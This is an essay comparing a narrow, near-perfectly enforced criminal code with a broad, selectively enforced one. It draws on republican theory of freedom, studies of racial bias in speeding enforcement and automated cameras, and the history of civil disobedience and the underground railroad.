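Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador, was charged over a 2022 traffic stop after which officers had let him drive on. A judge dismissed the charges as vindictive in May, according to Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026), which adds that claims of vindictive prosecution rarely succeed. The case shows that officials can use an unpunished breach against someone years later, and that courts sometimes stop them, but only after the defendant has been through a prosecution.

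A shorter law would not have prevented every case of this kind. Jackson thought the greatest danger was that a prosecutor "will pick people that he thinks he should get" and then look for an offence. In 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to charge Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against him. The indictment that followed alleged bank fraud and a false statement to a lender, and the narrow order keeps fraud among its 20 crimes. Career prosecutors had judged the evidence insufficient, and a court dismissed the case because the new prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Repealing 380 prohibitions makes it harder for officials to find a true charge against someone they have singled out, but it does much less to stop them from bringing a false one.

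### Is it enough to be exposed?

Philosophers most dispute the premise that exposure alone makes people unfree. Carter and Kramer, who measure freedom by counting combinations of acts, think that talk of domination is largely a roundabout way of describing how likely interference is. Pettit replies that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and some leave domination in place. If a slave's master becomes kinder, the slave is safer but still under the master's power.

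Carter and Kramer can explain much of what republicans object to. If a driver can get off with a warning only by being deferential, the driver probably cannot speed, argue with the officer, and still go home without a ticket. The officer's power removes that combination of acts even on days when nobody gets a ticket. The remaining dispute is about powers that their holders would never use in any circumstances, which matters little when comparing legal orders because police and prosecutors do use their powers.

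Non-domination comes in degrees, and it depends largely on how much an official can do to someone. An officer who can impose a £100 fine has far less power over a person than a slave owner has. People would be much less dominated under a broad set of parking rules than under a broad set of crimes that carry ten years in prison.

### What repeal does and what enforcement adds

Most of the gain in the republican argument comes from repealing laws. The narrow-imperfect order has the same 20 prohibitions but punishes only 2% of breaches. Its police have no true charge to hold in reserve against someone who has never robbed or defrauded anyone, so the low rate of enforcement does not put that person at their mercy. Anyone who wanted only to escape selective prosecution could therefore shorten the law without changing how it is enforced.

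Near-certain enforcement matters to republicans for a different reason. Without effective law, people live at the mercy of whoever is stronger. A woman whose husband knows that the police never respond to violence at home is under his power even when he does not hit her. If the police nearly always respond, he loses that power. Republicans therefore say that a law against assault creates freedom rather than just transferring it from one person to another.

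Near-certain enforcement also leaves some discretion. Out of 10,000 breaches, the narrow order misses 100. If the misses are accidents, nobody gains power from them. If an official can decide which 100 to ignore, that official can promise a friend impunity, which is a much greater advantage where almost everyone else is punished. Officials in the narrow order may be able to pick exceptions, much as those in the broad order can pick targets. The victims of anyone exempted would then have no protection. An order that enforces nearly everything therefore has a particular reason to record each case it lets go.

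### The law's scope and the apparatus's reach

In his Anchoring Truths essay, Steven Foster concedes that perfect enforcement might finally make the saying "show me the man, and I'll show you the crime" obsolete. He still opposes it, largely because an aspiring tyrant who won office would take over the system and write oppressive rules for it to enforce. This objection is the strongest reply to the argument for the narrow order, and it applies even if all four premises are true.

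The reply depends on the difference between the law's scope today and the apparatus's reach, which is everything the existing sensors, records and devices could detect and respond to if the people running them changed the instructions. A camera that fines drivers at 80 mph can fine them at 60 if someone changes a setting. A microphone that can recognise an assault in a kitchen can probably recognise a forbidden joke too.

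| Legal order | Scope today | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Broad order with patrol officers | 400 acts | About one breach in 50, until the government hires many more officers |
| Narrow order with general-purpose cameras and microphones | 20 acts | Perhaps most of the 400, as soon as somebody changes the list |
| Narrow order with single-purpose devices | 20 acts | Little more than the 20 |

The government of the broad order would need roughly fifty times its present capacity to enforce its whole code. Building that capacity would take years, and voters would see it happening. A narrow order with general-purpose equipment already has the capacity to enforce more laws. Its people are in the position of the colonists Priestley described, who paid only a penny in tax but could be made to pay their last penny by the same power.

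In a country that always enforced a short list of crimes, power would belong to whoever wrote the list and ran the enforcement equipment. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI enforcement to give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the AI agents, which might be companies that enforce or ignore laws to suit their business, or authoritarian governments that want to suppress dissent. Citing Fuller and Raz, Kolt adds that rules that adapt in real time would not be general or public and would amount to arbitrary power. If so, a country with few crimes could dominate people by issuing such rules, called microdirectives, without adding a crime to its published list.

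Far-reaching power need not amount to domination, though, because effective rules may control its use. Germany's motorways have gantries that photograph number plates to check that lorries have paid a toll. The data could help to catch speeding drivers or trace suspects, but the toll statute forbids using it for anything except checking tolls, so a police chief can't simply decide to take it. Parliament could still repeal the restriction, so the statute controls the police and the toll operator more securely than it controls the legislature.

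Reach also depends on the method of enforcement. A sensor that measures only alcohol on a driver's breath cannot be used against a newspaper. Police usually learn of murders without a camera in every room, because somebody finds a body or reports a person missing. To enforce the law in 99% of assaults at home, they would need equipment indoors or some other way of learning about attacks that victims do not report. The two republican aims then conflict, because the equipment that best protects a woman from a violent husband may also give the state the most power over her.

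### Could any large enough group dominate?

Some critics think republicans ask for something no society can provide. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that constitutions and courts restrain the powerful only because enough people uphold them. If a large enough group agreed to stop upholding them, nobody could prevent its members from doing as they liked to anyone. Every society contains people who could form such a group. So if an unused power to interfere makes people unfree, everybody is always unfree.

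Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher at Berkeley, raises the related objection that a state strong enough to protect people from their neighbours is strong enough to invade their lives itself. Giving citizens control of the state doesn't remove that power, because the other citizens could combine and use it. Kolodny concludes that people's real objection is to having to live as somebody's inferior, and that the mere possibility of interference is the wrong thing to worry about.

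Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson in 2018, arguing that millions of people who could in principle combine are not yet an agent with the power to interfere. They would first have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust one another to carry it out, while institutions and shared norms gave each of them reasons to refuse. Similarly, someone who could learn to pick locks does not yet have the power to open a locked door. On this view, a group dominates only once it has organised itself well enough to act.

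That seems a good answer for ordinary societies, but it relies on cooperation being difficult. Automated enforcement makes cooperation less necessary. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants to watch some 16 million people, and a group that wanted to control the country needed most of them to cooperate. If the same work required only a few hundred engineers and officials, a much smaller conspiracy would count as organised, and fewer people would be able to refuse orders. The objection is therefore stronger against a narrow order with a large reach than against the societies that Simpson and Kolodny had in mind.

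### Controls that would pass Pettit's test

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that citizens must share control over the state equally, and that this control must be effective and must not depend on the government's willingness to go along. His rough test of whether people have enough control is that, when an official decision goes against them, they can regard it as tough luck and have no reason to see a hostile will behind it.

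A driver fined for doing 85 under an 80 limit could see it that way if every other driver at 85 got the same fine, including the transport minister. For her to know that, the operator would have to publish the rules the machine actually applies, every change to them and the reasons for it, and a record of breaches that brought no response. An outside auditor with access to the raw data would have to check the record, because an operator protecting a friend would leave that friend's breaches out.

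She would also need somewhere to contest the fine and the rule behind it. Pettit's approach requires impartial bodies that are open to everyone on equal terms. The narrow order would therefore need to offer a free appeal to a tribunal outside the enforcement agency, with publicly funded help for people who could not prepare a case. The tribunal would need the power to make the operator correct an error in every affected case, a power nobody had in the early years of Robodebt. The order would also have to drop the rule in *Armstrong*, so that someone who claimed the system had singled her out could see the selection records without first proving what was in them.

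These measures would control how officials apply the list, but they would do little to limit who can change it. To limit that, the agency running the equipment should have no say in what the law prohibits, and the legislature should have no direct access to the equipment. A new prohibition could take effect only after a public vote, a court's confirmation and a fixed delay, much as Bob returns Andrea's key only on notice. The court would also need a practical way to stop the system, such as holding a cryptographic key that the system needs to run. If the court could only ask the operator to switch it off, control would still depend on the operator's goodwill.

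Even then, a determined majority that held the legislature and the courts could remove each safeguard in turn. The only protection against that is to limit what the state can monitor, by using single-purpose devices where they work and doing without general surveillance where they don't. The law would then be enforced less reliably against some of the 20 crimes. If police relied on emergency calls, neighbours and doctors to learn of assaults at home, they might respond to half of them instead of 99%, and the people left unprotected would be those already dominated by someone at home.

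## Discretion: mercy, judgment and favouritism

An official who can choose whom to pursue can also show mercy. Suppose a man is driving a woman in labour to hospital at 95 mph, at three in the morning, on an almost empty motorway. A patrol officer who stops them can see why he is speeding and may let him go, or drive ahead with the siren on. If a speed camera caught him instead, he would get the same fine as anyone else doing 95. Near-certain enforcement protects drivers from being singled out by an officer who dislikes their bumper sticker, but it also leaves no one to make an exception when there is a good reason for speeding.

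Officials have this kind of discretion at every stage of a case. The police can ignore the man, warn him, fine him or report him for prosecution. A prosecutor can drop the case or choose a lesser charge. A court can convict him but impose no punishment, which English law calls an absolute discharge. If the case is serious enough for a jury, the jurors can acquit without giving reasons, and some have done so because they thought the law itself unjust. Most cases never get that far. In *Police Authority and Practices*, the Yale law professor Richard Donnelly (1962) wrote that a policeman settles more cases informally than he takes to court, and considered this a moral as well as an administrative necessity.

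Discretion has three uses. It lets officials spare people in situations that lawmakers did not foresee. It also lets them match the response to the wrong, so an officer can warn rather than fine a driver who was speeding to hospital with a woman in early labour, when 80 would have been fast enough. Finally, it lets them save their effort for more urgent work, as when an officer lets a speeding car go because of a crash five miles ahead.

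In his 1963 article *Police discretion*, Herman Goldstein illustrated the rationing of enforcement with parking meters. A city manager told his council that he could assign so few officers that they would rarely check any given meter, or he could post an officer at every meter. He suggested that the council choose a level between these extremes by deciding how many officers to pay for. Cameras make the second extreme affordable, so officials no longer need to ration enforcement. They still need some way to make exceptions for cases the law did not foresee and to match the response to the offence.

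Rare enforcement also hides a rule's faults. Suppose drivers break a speed limit a million times a year, and 1,000 of those trips are real emergencies. If officers responded to 2% of breaches, they would meet about 20 of the emergency drivers and could let most of them go. A system that fined 99% of breaches would fine 990 of the emergency drivers.

### Laws that assume leniency

Hartzog and colleagues, whose student programmers produced such different versions of one speed limit, agree with jerf that legislators expected enforcement to be expensive, and add that legislators also expected it to be lenient. They conclude that a government that automates one part of enforcement should deliberately keep another part slow and human. For example, a person should review the recordings if cameras do the watching, or hear the appeals if software makes the decisions. An Iowa City ordinance goes further,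 allowing automatic traffic cameras only if an officer at the scene sees the offence and tickets the driver on the spot.

Their example of human review is Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked every red-light camera case before a ticket went out. He had about 40 cases each morning, spent a few hours on them and rejected about 20%. He rejected cases when the photograph was poor, he could not identify the driver, a large vehicle hid the line, or the car was only just over it. These are mostly doubts about what happened or who was driving. If the man on his way to the maternity ward had run a red light in Modesto, a sharp photograph would have passed these checks, because it would not have shown why he was in a hurry. If an officer had stopped him instead, he could have explained, and the officer could have checked the passenger seat.

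Slow enforcement alone would not much help a driver who speeds because of an emergency either. A city that had time to process only half of its camera tickets would let off half of the drivers with emergencies and half of the reckless ones. Hartzog and colleagues also want to preserve human judgment where the sensors' data may be incomplete, which they call indeterminacy. This is closer to what the driver needs. They acknowledge that keeping police discretion also keeps its known problems, including racial stereotyping.

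The point about how legislators wrote existing laws is weaker against a narrow order. A legislature that expected 99% enforcement could write its 20 prohibitions accordingly, just as Parliament might set a motorway limit of 80 if it meant to enforce the limit. But Hartzog and colleagues also cite an older argument from Plato's *Statesman*, that people and their actions differ too much for a general rule to prescribe what is best in every case. This argument applies to any law, so a list of 20 prohibitions would still produce some hard cases, though fewer than a list of 400.

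### Is there a duty not to enforce?

In *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, the legal scholar W. Robert Thomas (2024) compares almost the same two systems as this report. "Core City" has a minimal set of laws against murder, assault, robbery and the like, and enforces them as fully as it can. "Broad Society" has too many laws, some of them overlapping, and remains workable because it does not enforce them fully. Thomas prefers Broad Society. He argues that every state has a general duty not to enforce its laws to the maximum, though stronger reasons can override it, and that having fewer laws does not remove this duty.

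Thomas admits that some of his arguments weaken in Core City. Enforcing a jaywalking law to the maximum would waste money that could repair the streets, but a murder may be worth solving at almost any price. Cheap sensors weaken this argument from cost further. Thomas also thinks that heavy enforcement crowds out better reasons for obeying, but he concedes that this "rings a bit hollow" for murder, since few people refrain from killing only because they fear the police.

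Thomas argues more successfully that full enforcement would be oppressive. In a Los Angeles programme called Operation LASER, police contacted the people they had singled out, directly or through friends and family, more than thirty times a week. Thomas asks whether this would be acceptable if its only purpose were to prevent serious crimes. It probably would not be, but the objection is to the method of enforcement. A police force that solved 99% of burglaries from fingerprints and DNA, without watching anyone in advance, would enforce the law as fully and intrude much less.

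Thomas also objects to the message that maximal enforcement sends. He thinks it treats citizens as would-be criminals, and that this is worse in Core City because the state there doubts whether people can refrain even from grave wrongs. That seems overstated. Locking a shop at night does not insult everyone who walks past, and a murder victim's relatives are likely to see a thorough investigation as respect. Thomas adds that pursuing bicycle thieves as relentlessly as serial killers would blur the difference between them. Core City could still mark the difference in the sentences it gives, though Thomas acknowledges in a footnote that people read meaning into sentences too.

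Thomas thinks Broad Society's overlapping laws are useful in two ways. A conviction for domestic violence condemns a betrayal of intimate trust, which a conviction for assault does not. Old laws can also serve new purposes, and his example is an American statute against bribing foreign officials that lawyers now use to protect human rights. Core City could gain the first advantage without prohibiting anything more, by letting courts record that an assault was domestic. It could not easily gain the second, because officials who can revive a spare law when they need it could also use it against somebody they dislike.

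Thomas ends more cautiously than he begins, allowing that someone could reasonably prefer Core City's laws with Broad Society's enforcement (the narrow-imperfect order). He also finds it hard to imagine an official citing the general duty as a reason to spare a particular offender, and suggests that the duty may govern how a state designs its institutions. If so, the duty would not protect the man driving to hospital, because a state could fulfil it by leaving a tenth of all breaches unpunished and still fine him.

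### Decisions that nobody sees

One argument against discretion is that leniency usually leaves no record for a judge or newspaper to examine, whereas an arrest produces paperwork, a defence lawyer and perhaps a trial. In *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, first published in 1960, Joseph Goldstein (1998) observed that legislatures write criminal laws as if the police would enforce all of them, but officers' decisions not to act largely determine where enforcement stops.

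Goldstein's examples were less sympathetic than a rush to the maternity ward. Police overlooked offences by drug users who worked as informants, and they dropped serious assault cases when the victim would not sign a complaint. In the assault cases, the officer's leniency worked against the victim, who might have been too frightened to sign.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, warned in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate." If one officer lets a father-to-be go and another fines a man with the same emergency but a foreign accent, neither driver will learn how the other was treated. Davis wanted officials to give up only the discretion they did not need, and to confine, structure and check the rest.

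A police force could confine its officers' discretion over speeding by ruling that nobody gets a ticket below 79 mph and nobody above 100 gets off with a warning. It could structure the decisions in between by publishing the reasons that justify a warning, such as a medical emergency, and requiring officers to record which one applied. It could check those decisions by having an outsider review a sample. An officer could still let a driver off with a warning, but other people could find out that it had happened and why.

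### Nine miles an hour over the limit

Researchers can seldom observe leniency, because most records show only the penalties imposed. The economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found an exception in Florida, where a ticket for driving 10 mph over the limit costs roughly $75 more than a ticket for 9 over. Highway patrol officers usually know a driver's speed from radar, but they can write a lower one on the ticket. *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), the economists' summary for EconoFact, reports that more than 30% of drivers the patrol stopped got tickets for exactly 9 over, and that under 1% of tickets were for 8 or 10 over. Drivers do not choose their speeds that precisely, so officers must have been reducing fines by recording lower speeds.

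White drivers got more of these discounts. Among tickets from 2005 to 2015, 34% of those given to white drivers were for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of those given to black and Hispanic drivers. Judging by tickets from the roughly one-third of officers who almost never gave discounts, minority drivers were going only about 1 mph faster, too little to account for the gap. Tickets do not record the speed on the radar, but those officers' tickets show how fast drivers were really going. An earlier version of the study, Goncalves and Mello (2018), estimated that treating minority drivers as officers treated white drivers in the same area would remove 83% of the gap.

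The published version of *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) estimates that 42% of officers discriminated. That is too many to solve the problem by dismissing a few, and EconoFact reports that removing the worst 5% would have reduced the gap very little. Moving officers between counties would have almost closed it, because the strictest officers worked disproportionately in counties with many minority drivers. The study may understate the favouritism, since the records omit drivers who were let off with a warning.

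*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), another Florida study, examined the earlier decision of whether to give a ticket at all. It used about 19 million location readings from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, cameras could reduce such selective enforcement, but the findings may not hold beyond Lyft or Florida.

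Racial disparities in speeding stops vary from city to city. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, a study of ten American cities, adjusted for how much people drove and how often they sped in each police beat. After this adjustment, police on average made more speeding stops in beats with more non-white residents. This disparity was strong in Mesa, Arizona, but in Houston police made more stops in whiter areas.

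A defender of discretion might accept some bias if officers were good at judging which drivers needed a harsh fine. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, tested this with data on highway patrol officers. Harsher fines reduced later traffic offences and crashes, but the officers' discretion over fines made the roads less safe, with more crashes than there would have been under a fixed schedule of fines. About half of this loss of safety arose because officers gave harsh fines to the drivers who were least deterred by them. Goncalves and Mello attribute this to a preference for punishing drivers who were likely to reoffend, who also respond least to a bigger fine. These officers may have been matching the penalty to what they thought a driver deserved.

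### Cameras and the roads they watch

If officers favour some drivers over others, an obvious remedy is a camera that can't tell them apart. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) tested that remedy in Chicago in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*. They estimated the racial mix of drivers on each road from mobile-phone location data on about 46 million trips, then compared it with around 650,000 police stops and over 700,000 camera tickets from 2019. On a street where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers made up about 70% of those police stopped but 54% of those who got speed-camera tickets, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024).

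The comparison is imperfect because police reports state the driver's race but camera tickets do not. The researchers inferred it from the neighbourhood to which the city posted each ticket, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. They also had to assume that drivers of each race speed past cameras about as often as they commit other traffic offences. Even so, a gap of 16 percentage points is hard to attribute to those assumptions alone.

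ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same city's cameras. Between 2015 and 2019, households in majority-Black postal districts received about four camera tickets each, while those in majority-white districts received fewer than two. The two findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the drivers on a given road, whereas ProPublica counted tickets per household, and households in some districts may drive more or use faster roads.

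The roads seem to explain much of the difference. One camera is on West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood, beside a steel plant on a busy four-lane road with a 30 mph limit. Another is on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, on a road with the same limit but only two lanes, bright crosswalks and a concrete island. In 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five.

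Neither camera picked out drivers by race, but officials had decided where to put the cameras, which streets to make safer and how fast a driver could go before getting a ticket. In March 2021 the city began sending tickets at 6 mph over the limit, a change the mayor had proposed six months after researchers showed officials that mainly Black districts received the largest share of camera tickets. Automation had moved discretion from hundreds of roadside stops to a few decisions at City Hall. Those decisions affected far more people but were easier to see, because the council voted on the change and reporters could count the tickets.

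The fines then widened the gap. A $100 ticket could grow to $244 with late penalties. Almost half of low-income residents' tickets incurred extra charges, compared with 17% of richer residents' tickets. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a report the city commissioned, Sutton and Tilahun conclude that automation does not eliminate inequality and that camera locations and fine structures can add to it. Chicago therefore provides some support for Thomas's further claim that even neutral enforcement would fall mainly on people already exposed to it. But removing the cameras could hurt the same people. ProPublica reports Sutton and Tilahun's estimate that speed cameras reduced fatal and severe crashes by 15%, and Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents.

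### How much a short list leaves to judgment

Officials in a narrow order need much less discretion to ration their effort, because they respond to 99% of breaches. They still have to decide how many detectives to put on each case, but they no longer choose which offenders to ignore. Repealing 380 prohibitions also removes many of the cases in which officers now show mercy, such as that of the fruit seller without a permit.

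The need to match the response to the wrong does not shrink in the same way. Two drivers at 85 mph have done much the same thing, but killings can differ greatly. One person may have given a dying husband an overdose because he begged for it, and another may have shot a stranger for money. Thefts range from a sandwich to a pension fund. Fixed sentences for the 20 grave crimes would treat these cases alike, so judges in the narrow order must be able to choose a sentence, probably with more latitude than a parking code requires.

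Grave crimes also produce cases that no legislature would think to write into law. In 1884 two shipwrecked English sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed and ate their dying cabin boy, Richard Parker, after weeks adrift in a small boat. The court held that necessity was no defence to murder and sentenced them to death. The Crown then showed mercy by reducing the sentence to six months in prison. This left the law against murder without an exception for necessity, and the decision was public, so anyone could criticise it.

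A narrow order could handle most of its cases like that, since courts can spend days on a homicide but not on a speeding ticket. Discretion would move from the roadside to a courtroom, where officials have to state their reasons. This would not work for the motorway with a limit of 80 and a camera on every stretch. Even a single exact prohibition can produce hundreds of thousands of breaches a year, and a hearing for each would cost far more than the fine.

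### Keeping leniency when a machine enforces the law

Legislators can write exceptions in advance. British speed limits already exempt fire engines, ambulances and police cars when keeping to the limit would hinder their work, and Parliament could extend this to anyone driving a woman in labour. The man would know before he set out that he was within the law, and he would not depend on an officer's sympathy. But a speed camera cannot confirm that a passenger is in labour, so somebody would still have to verify his claim. A driver with a bleeding child would also get no help unless legislators had provided for that case too.

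A necessity defence covers both drivers, because it excuses breaking the law to avoid a greater harm without listing the harms. Hartzog and colleagues suggest it might justify speeding to get someone to hospital. The defence is a standard, so the driver learns only afterwards whether a court agrees. English courts recognise a strict version called duress of circumstances, which requires a threat of death or serious injury. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver drove his stepson to work because his wife had threatened to kill herself if he didn't. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the trial judge had ruled the defence out. An uncomplicated labour might not meet the strict test. A defence in court also can't help a driver whose car cannot exceed 80, so a preventive device needs an override that works at the time.

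Review after the penalty is cheaper than a trial and lets an official consider an explanation that the camera could not record, but it helps only those who ask for it. Someone who works two jobs and pays the fine late is probably less likely than others to appeal, so the city should at least suspend the fine and any late charges until it has answered. Reviewers can also bring back bias, as Florida's officers did. A reviewer who saw the explanation and the evidence, but not the driver's name, photograph or address, would have less opportunity to favour some drivers over others.

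Graded fines match the penalty to the breach without relying on anyone's judgment. Chicago charges $35 for driving 6 to 10 mph over the limit and $100 for anything faster, and it planned a trial of half-price fines for poorer residents. Finland ties fines for serious speeding to income, so the businessman Anders Wiklöf owed €121,000 in 2023 for driving at 82 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A scale that rose smoothly with speed would also have removed the $75 step that gave Florida's officers a reason to record speeds as 9 mph over the limit. But such a scale takes no account of why people were speeding, so the man doing 95 on the way to hospital would pay one of the highest fines.

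Leaving some breaches unpunished at random would preserve some of the leniency in today's system without letting anyone choose who benefits. Suppose the camera system that caught 990,000 breaches, 990 of them emergencies, cancelled one fine in ten by lottery. It would spare about 99 emergency drivers and 98,901 others, while 891 emergency drivers would still pay. If each fine was £100, the lottery would cost drivers the same on average as a certain fine of £90, so a government that wanted milder enforcement could simply lower the fine. A lottery would be much worse for serious crimes, because a victim would see one robber go free while another went to prison for the same act.

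The best arrangement for the motorway probably combines a broadly worded exception with review. A driver could press a button in the car to declare an emergency, which would override any limiter and suspend the fine. The driver would then have two weeks to send evidence, such as a note from the hospital, and a false declaration would double the fine. The operator would publish how many declarations it accepted and rejected, with reasons, so outsiders could check for favouritism. Drivers would lose some privacy, since they would have to give the state medical information that a patrol officer might have taken in at a glance. The review would also have to allow for honest mistakes. If a woman's contractions stopped on the way to hospital and the couple went home, they would have no hospital note, and a reviewer would have to decide whether to believe them.

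## The ability to disobey

The man driving to hospital does not object to the speed limit and breaks it only because of an emergency. Other people break a law because they think it is wrong, and some do so openly and wait for the police. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as breaking the law publicly, conscientiously and without violence in order to change a law or policy. Covert disobedience is breaking the law out of conscience or need in a way that works only if the authorities do not find out. Rawls called one form of it "conscientious evasion".

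Philosophers disagree about whether secret lawbreaking can count as civil disobedience. Edward Snowden secretly copied files on American surveillance, then publicly gave his name and reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* reports that some theorists, including Kimberley Brownlee, count this as civil because he took responsibility afterwards. Candice Delmas classes covert acts as uncivil, but does not assume that this makes them unjustified. For enforcement, this classification matters less than whether an act still achieves its purpose once the authorities know who did it. Snowden's leak did, because the newspapers already had the files.

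### Protesters who expect a penalty

People can still practise civil disobedience when punishment is certain, because they already expect to be punished. In April 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite a court order. He wrote from jail that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty." A judge sentenced him to five days in jail and a $50 fine. Rosa Parks had to pay $14, including court costs, for refusing to give up her seat on a Montgomery bus in 1955. Rawls thought that accepting the penalty shows fidelity to law, since the protester rejects a particular law or policy and not the whole legal order.

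King and Parks would probably have acted the same way if the chance of a penalty had been 99%. A large campaign is more sensitive to the odds. Suppose 1,000 people join a sit-in and the police would normally charge 100 of them, but near-certain enforcement raises that to 990. If the penalty is $14, the total cost rises from $1,400 to $13,860, an amount that a few church collections could cover. If it is a year in prison, the total sentence rises from 100 years to 990.

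Automated punishment might also ruin protest as a way to send a message. By early May 1963, Birmingham's police had arrested so many marchers, many of them schoolchildren, that the jails were full. King later wrote that appeals to conscience were not enough without "some form of constructive coercive power", and filling the jails gave the marchers some of that power. If cameras had identified each marcher and a computer had mailed the fines, newspapers would have had no arrests to photograph, and the city would have collected money instead of running out of jail space.

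Better detection can also stop a protest before it begins. Rawls wanted protesters to warn the authorities in advance. Critics, including Ronald Dworkin, objected that a warning lets the authorities prevent the protest, as they would if anti-nuclear activists announced a plan to trespass on a military base. If a city's software can detect a march forming, the police get that warning even if the marchers don't give it. The police could then prevent the march, even if the law provided only for punishment.

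### Helping people to escape from slavery

Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who hid a person escaping from slavery, or obstructed a capture, risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, more than three years' wages for a labourer. They could also owe $1,000 in damages for each person who got away. Most of the work of helping people escape depended on secrecy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from Maryland in 1838, complained in 1845 that some helpers talked so freely about the underground railroad that they had turned it into an "upperground railroad".

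Douglass did not publish the details of his escape until long after slavery had ended. He had taken a train north with the papers of a free Black sailor who looked nothing like him, and the conductor had only glanced at them. A scanner that compared his face with the papers would have stopped him. Someone helping a person escape today would need to use maps, send messages and transfer money, and a company or an AI assistant could refuse to provide any of these services.

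Weak enforcement let people go on helping for years. If each act of help had carried a 2% chance of a penalty, someone who helped 20 times would have had about a two-thirds chance of never being penalized. With a 99% chance, and the maximum sentence each time, the same person could have expected almost ten years in prison.

A few people would have accepted even a heavy penalty. In 1848 a federal jury found against Thomas Garrett, a Quaker merchant in Delaware who had helped a family escape slavery, and he had to pay heavy damages under an earlier fugitive slave law. He went on helping others, about 2,700 in all by his own count. But if the authorities find a helper while the fugitive is still in the house, they will send the fugitive back, however brave the helper is. Garrett could accept a penalty for himself, as Martin Luther King later did, but he could not accept re-enslavement for someone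 else.

When punishment is certain, people can still help fugitives, but the escapes will fail if the authorities detect the help quickly. If the authorities identified every helper a month later, after the fugitives had reached Canada, the helpers would go to prison but the escapes would have succeeded.

Weak enforcement helped criminals as well. In 1841 two men lured Solomon Northup, a free Black musician from New York, to Washington, where a slave trader bought him. He spent 12 years in slavery, and no court ever convicted his kidnappers. A narrow order that punished 99% of kidnappings would have given men like Northup far more protection. It is hard to leave gaps in enforcement that help people like Garrett without also helping kidnappers.

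### When the act is impossible

Prevention ends both kinds of disobedience for any act it covers. Calo imagines Rosa Parks never getting to the front of the bus, and Henry David Thoreau's tax being taken out of his pay. Thoreau had refused for years to pay a Massachusetts poll tax, in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, and spent a night in jail for it in 1846. If an employer had withheld the money, as employers now withhold income tax, Thoreau could not have refused to pay, and the constable would have had no reason to arrest him.

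Protesters can sometimes break a law other than the one they oppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they often have to, because nobody can directly disobey police brutality or a law that refuses to recognise their marriage. In *Civil Disobedience*, Suber (1999) gives trespass and traffic laws as examples of unobjectionable laws that protesters break. The illegality of a protest can matter to its message, and Rich thinks it did when opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards.

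The broad order has hundreds of minor laws that protesters could break to show how much they care, but the narrow order has hardly any. If trespass is not among the narrow order's 20 crimes, people can hold a sit-in without fear, but they can't show their commitment by risking arrest. To break any law, they would have to commit a grave crime, which would discredit most causes.

Protesters could also attack the enforcement equipment. In 2023, opponents of London's daily charge on older, more polluting vehicles damaged or stole hundreds of the cameras used to enforce it. Most of them acted in secret, and philosophers dispute whether damaging property can count as civil disobedience. Someone who disabled a device in public and waited for the police would have a better claim to be engaging in civil disobedience, so some open protest is possible even under a preventive system, unless its equipment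 is perfectly protected.

### Must a free society leave its laws breakable?

The case for leaving people able to break the law has four premises.

1. Any legislature may pass a gravely unjust law without recognising the injustice.
2. People are sometimes right to break such a law, openly or in secret.
3. Votes, lawsuits and lawful protests do not always protect the law's victims in time.
4. A free society must not make it impossible for people to do what is right when nothing else will work.

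If these claims are true, a free society must not use prevention to enforce a law that might turn out to be gravely unjust. The history of slavery supports the first three claims. People who had escaped slavery could not vote, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 barred them from testifying at the hearings on whether to send them back.

The last premise is the least secure, because it ignores everyone else who would use the same opportunity. Suppose one assault in 10,000 is a justified act of resistance. A device that prevented every assault would protect 9,999 victims for each justified person it stopped. For a law against helping migrants or refusing military service, the share of justified breaches could be much higher, and few breaches would injure anyone. The argument is therefore a good reason not to prevent breaches of that sort of law, but a weak reason not to prevent violence.

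The argument for preserving the ability to disobey is also weaker against guaranteed punishment than against prevention, because people can still protest openly if they accept the punishment. But people who rely on secrecy would lose nearly as much under fast and certain punishment as under prevention.

### A short list of grave wrongs

A defender of the narrow order can reply that its laws don't need to be breakable, because nobody would have a good reason to break them. Rich lists convictions that gave courts the chance to strike down unjust laws. Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving for marrying across racial lines. Texas convicted one man for burning a flag and two others for having sex with each other. None of these acts would be a crime in a country that prohibited only killing, assault, theft, fraud and the like. The laws that kept Black passengers at the back of the bus would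 not exist there either.

This reply assumes that the people who write the list can recognise a grave wrong, and past majorities were sure that they could. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were the standard account of English law, wrote in 1769 that sodomy was an offence "of a still deeper malignity" than rape. England hanged men for it until 1835 and did not abolish the death penalty for it until 1861. If Parliament had listed the 20 gravest crimes in that period, it would almost certainly have included sodomy.

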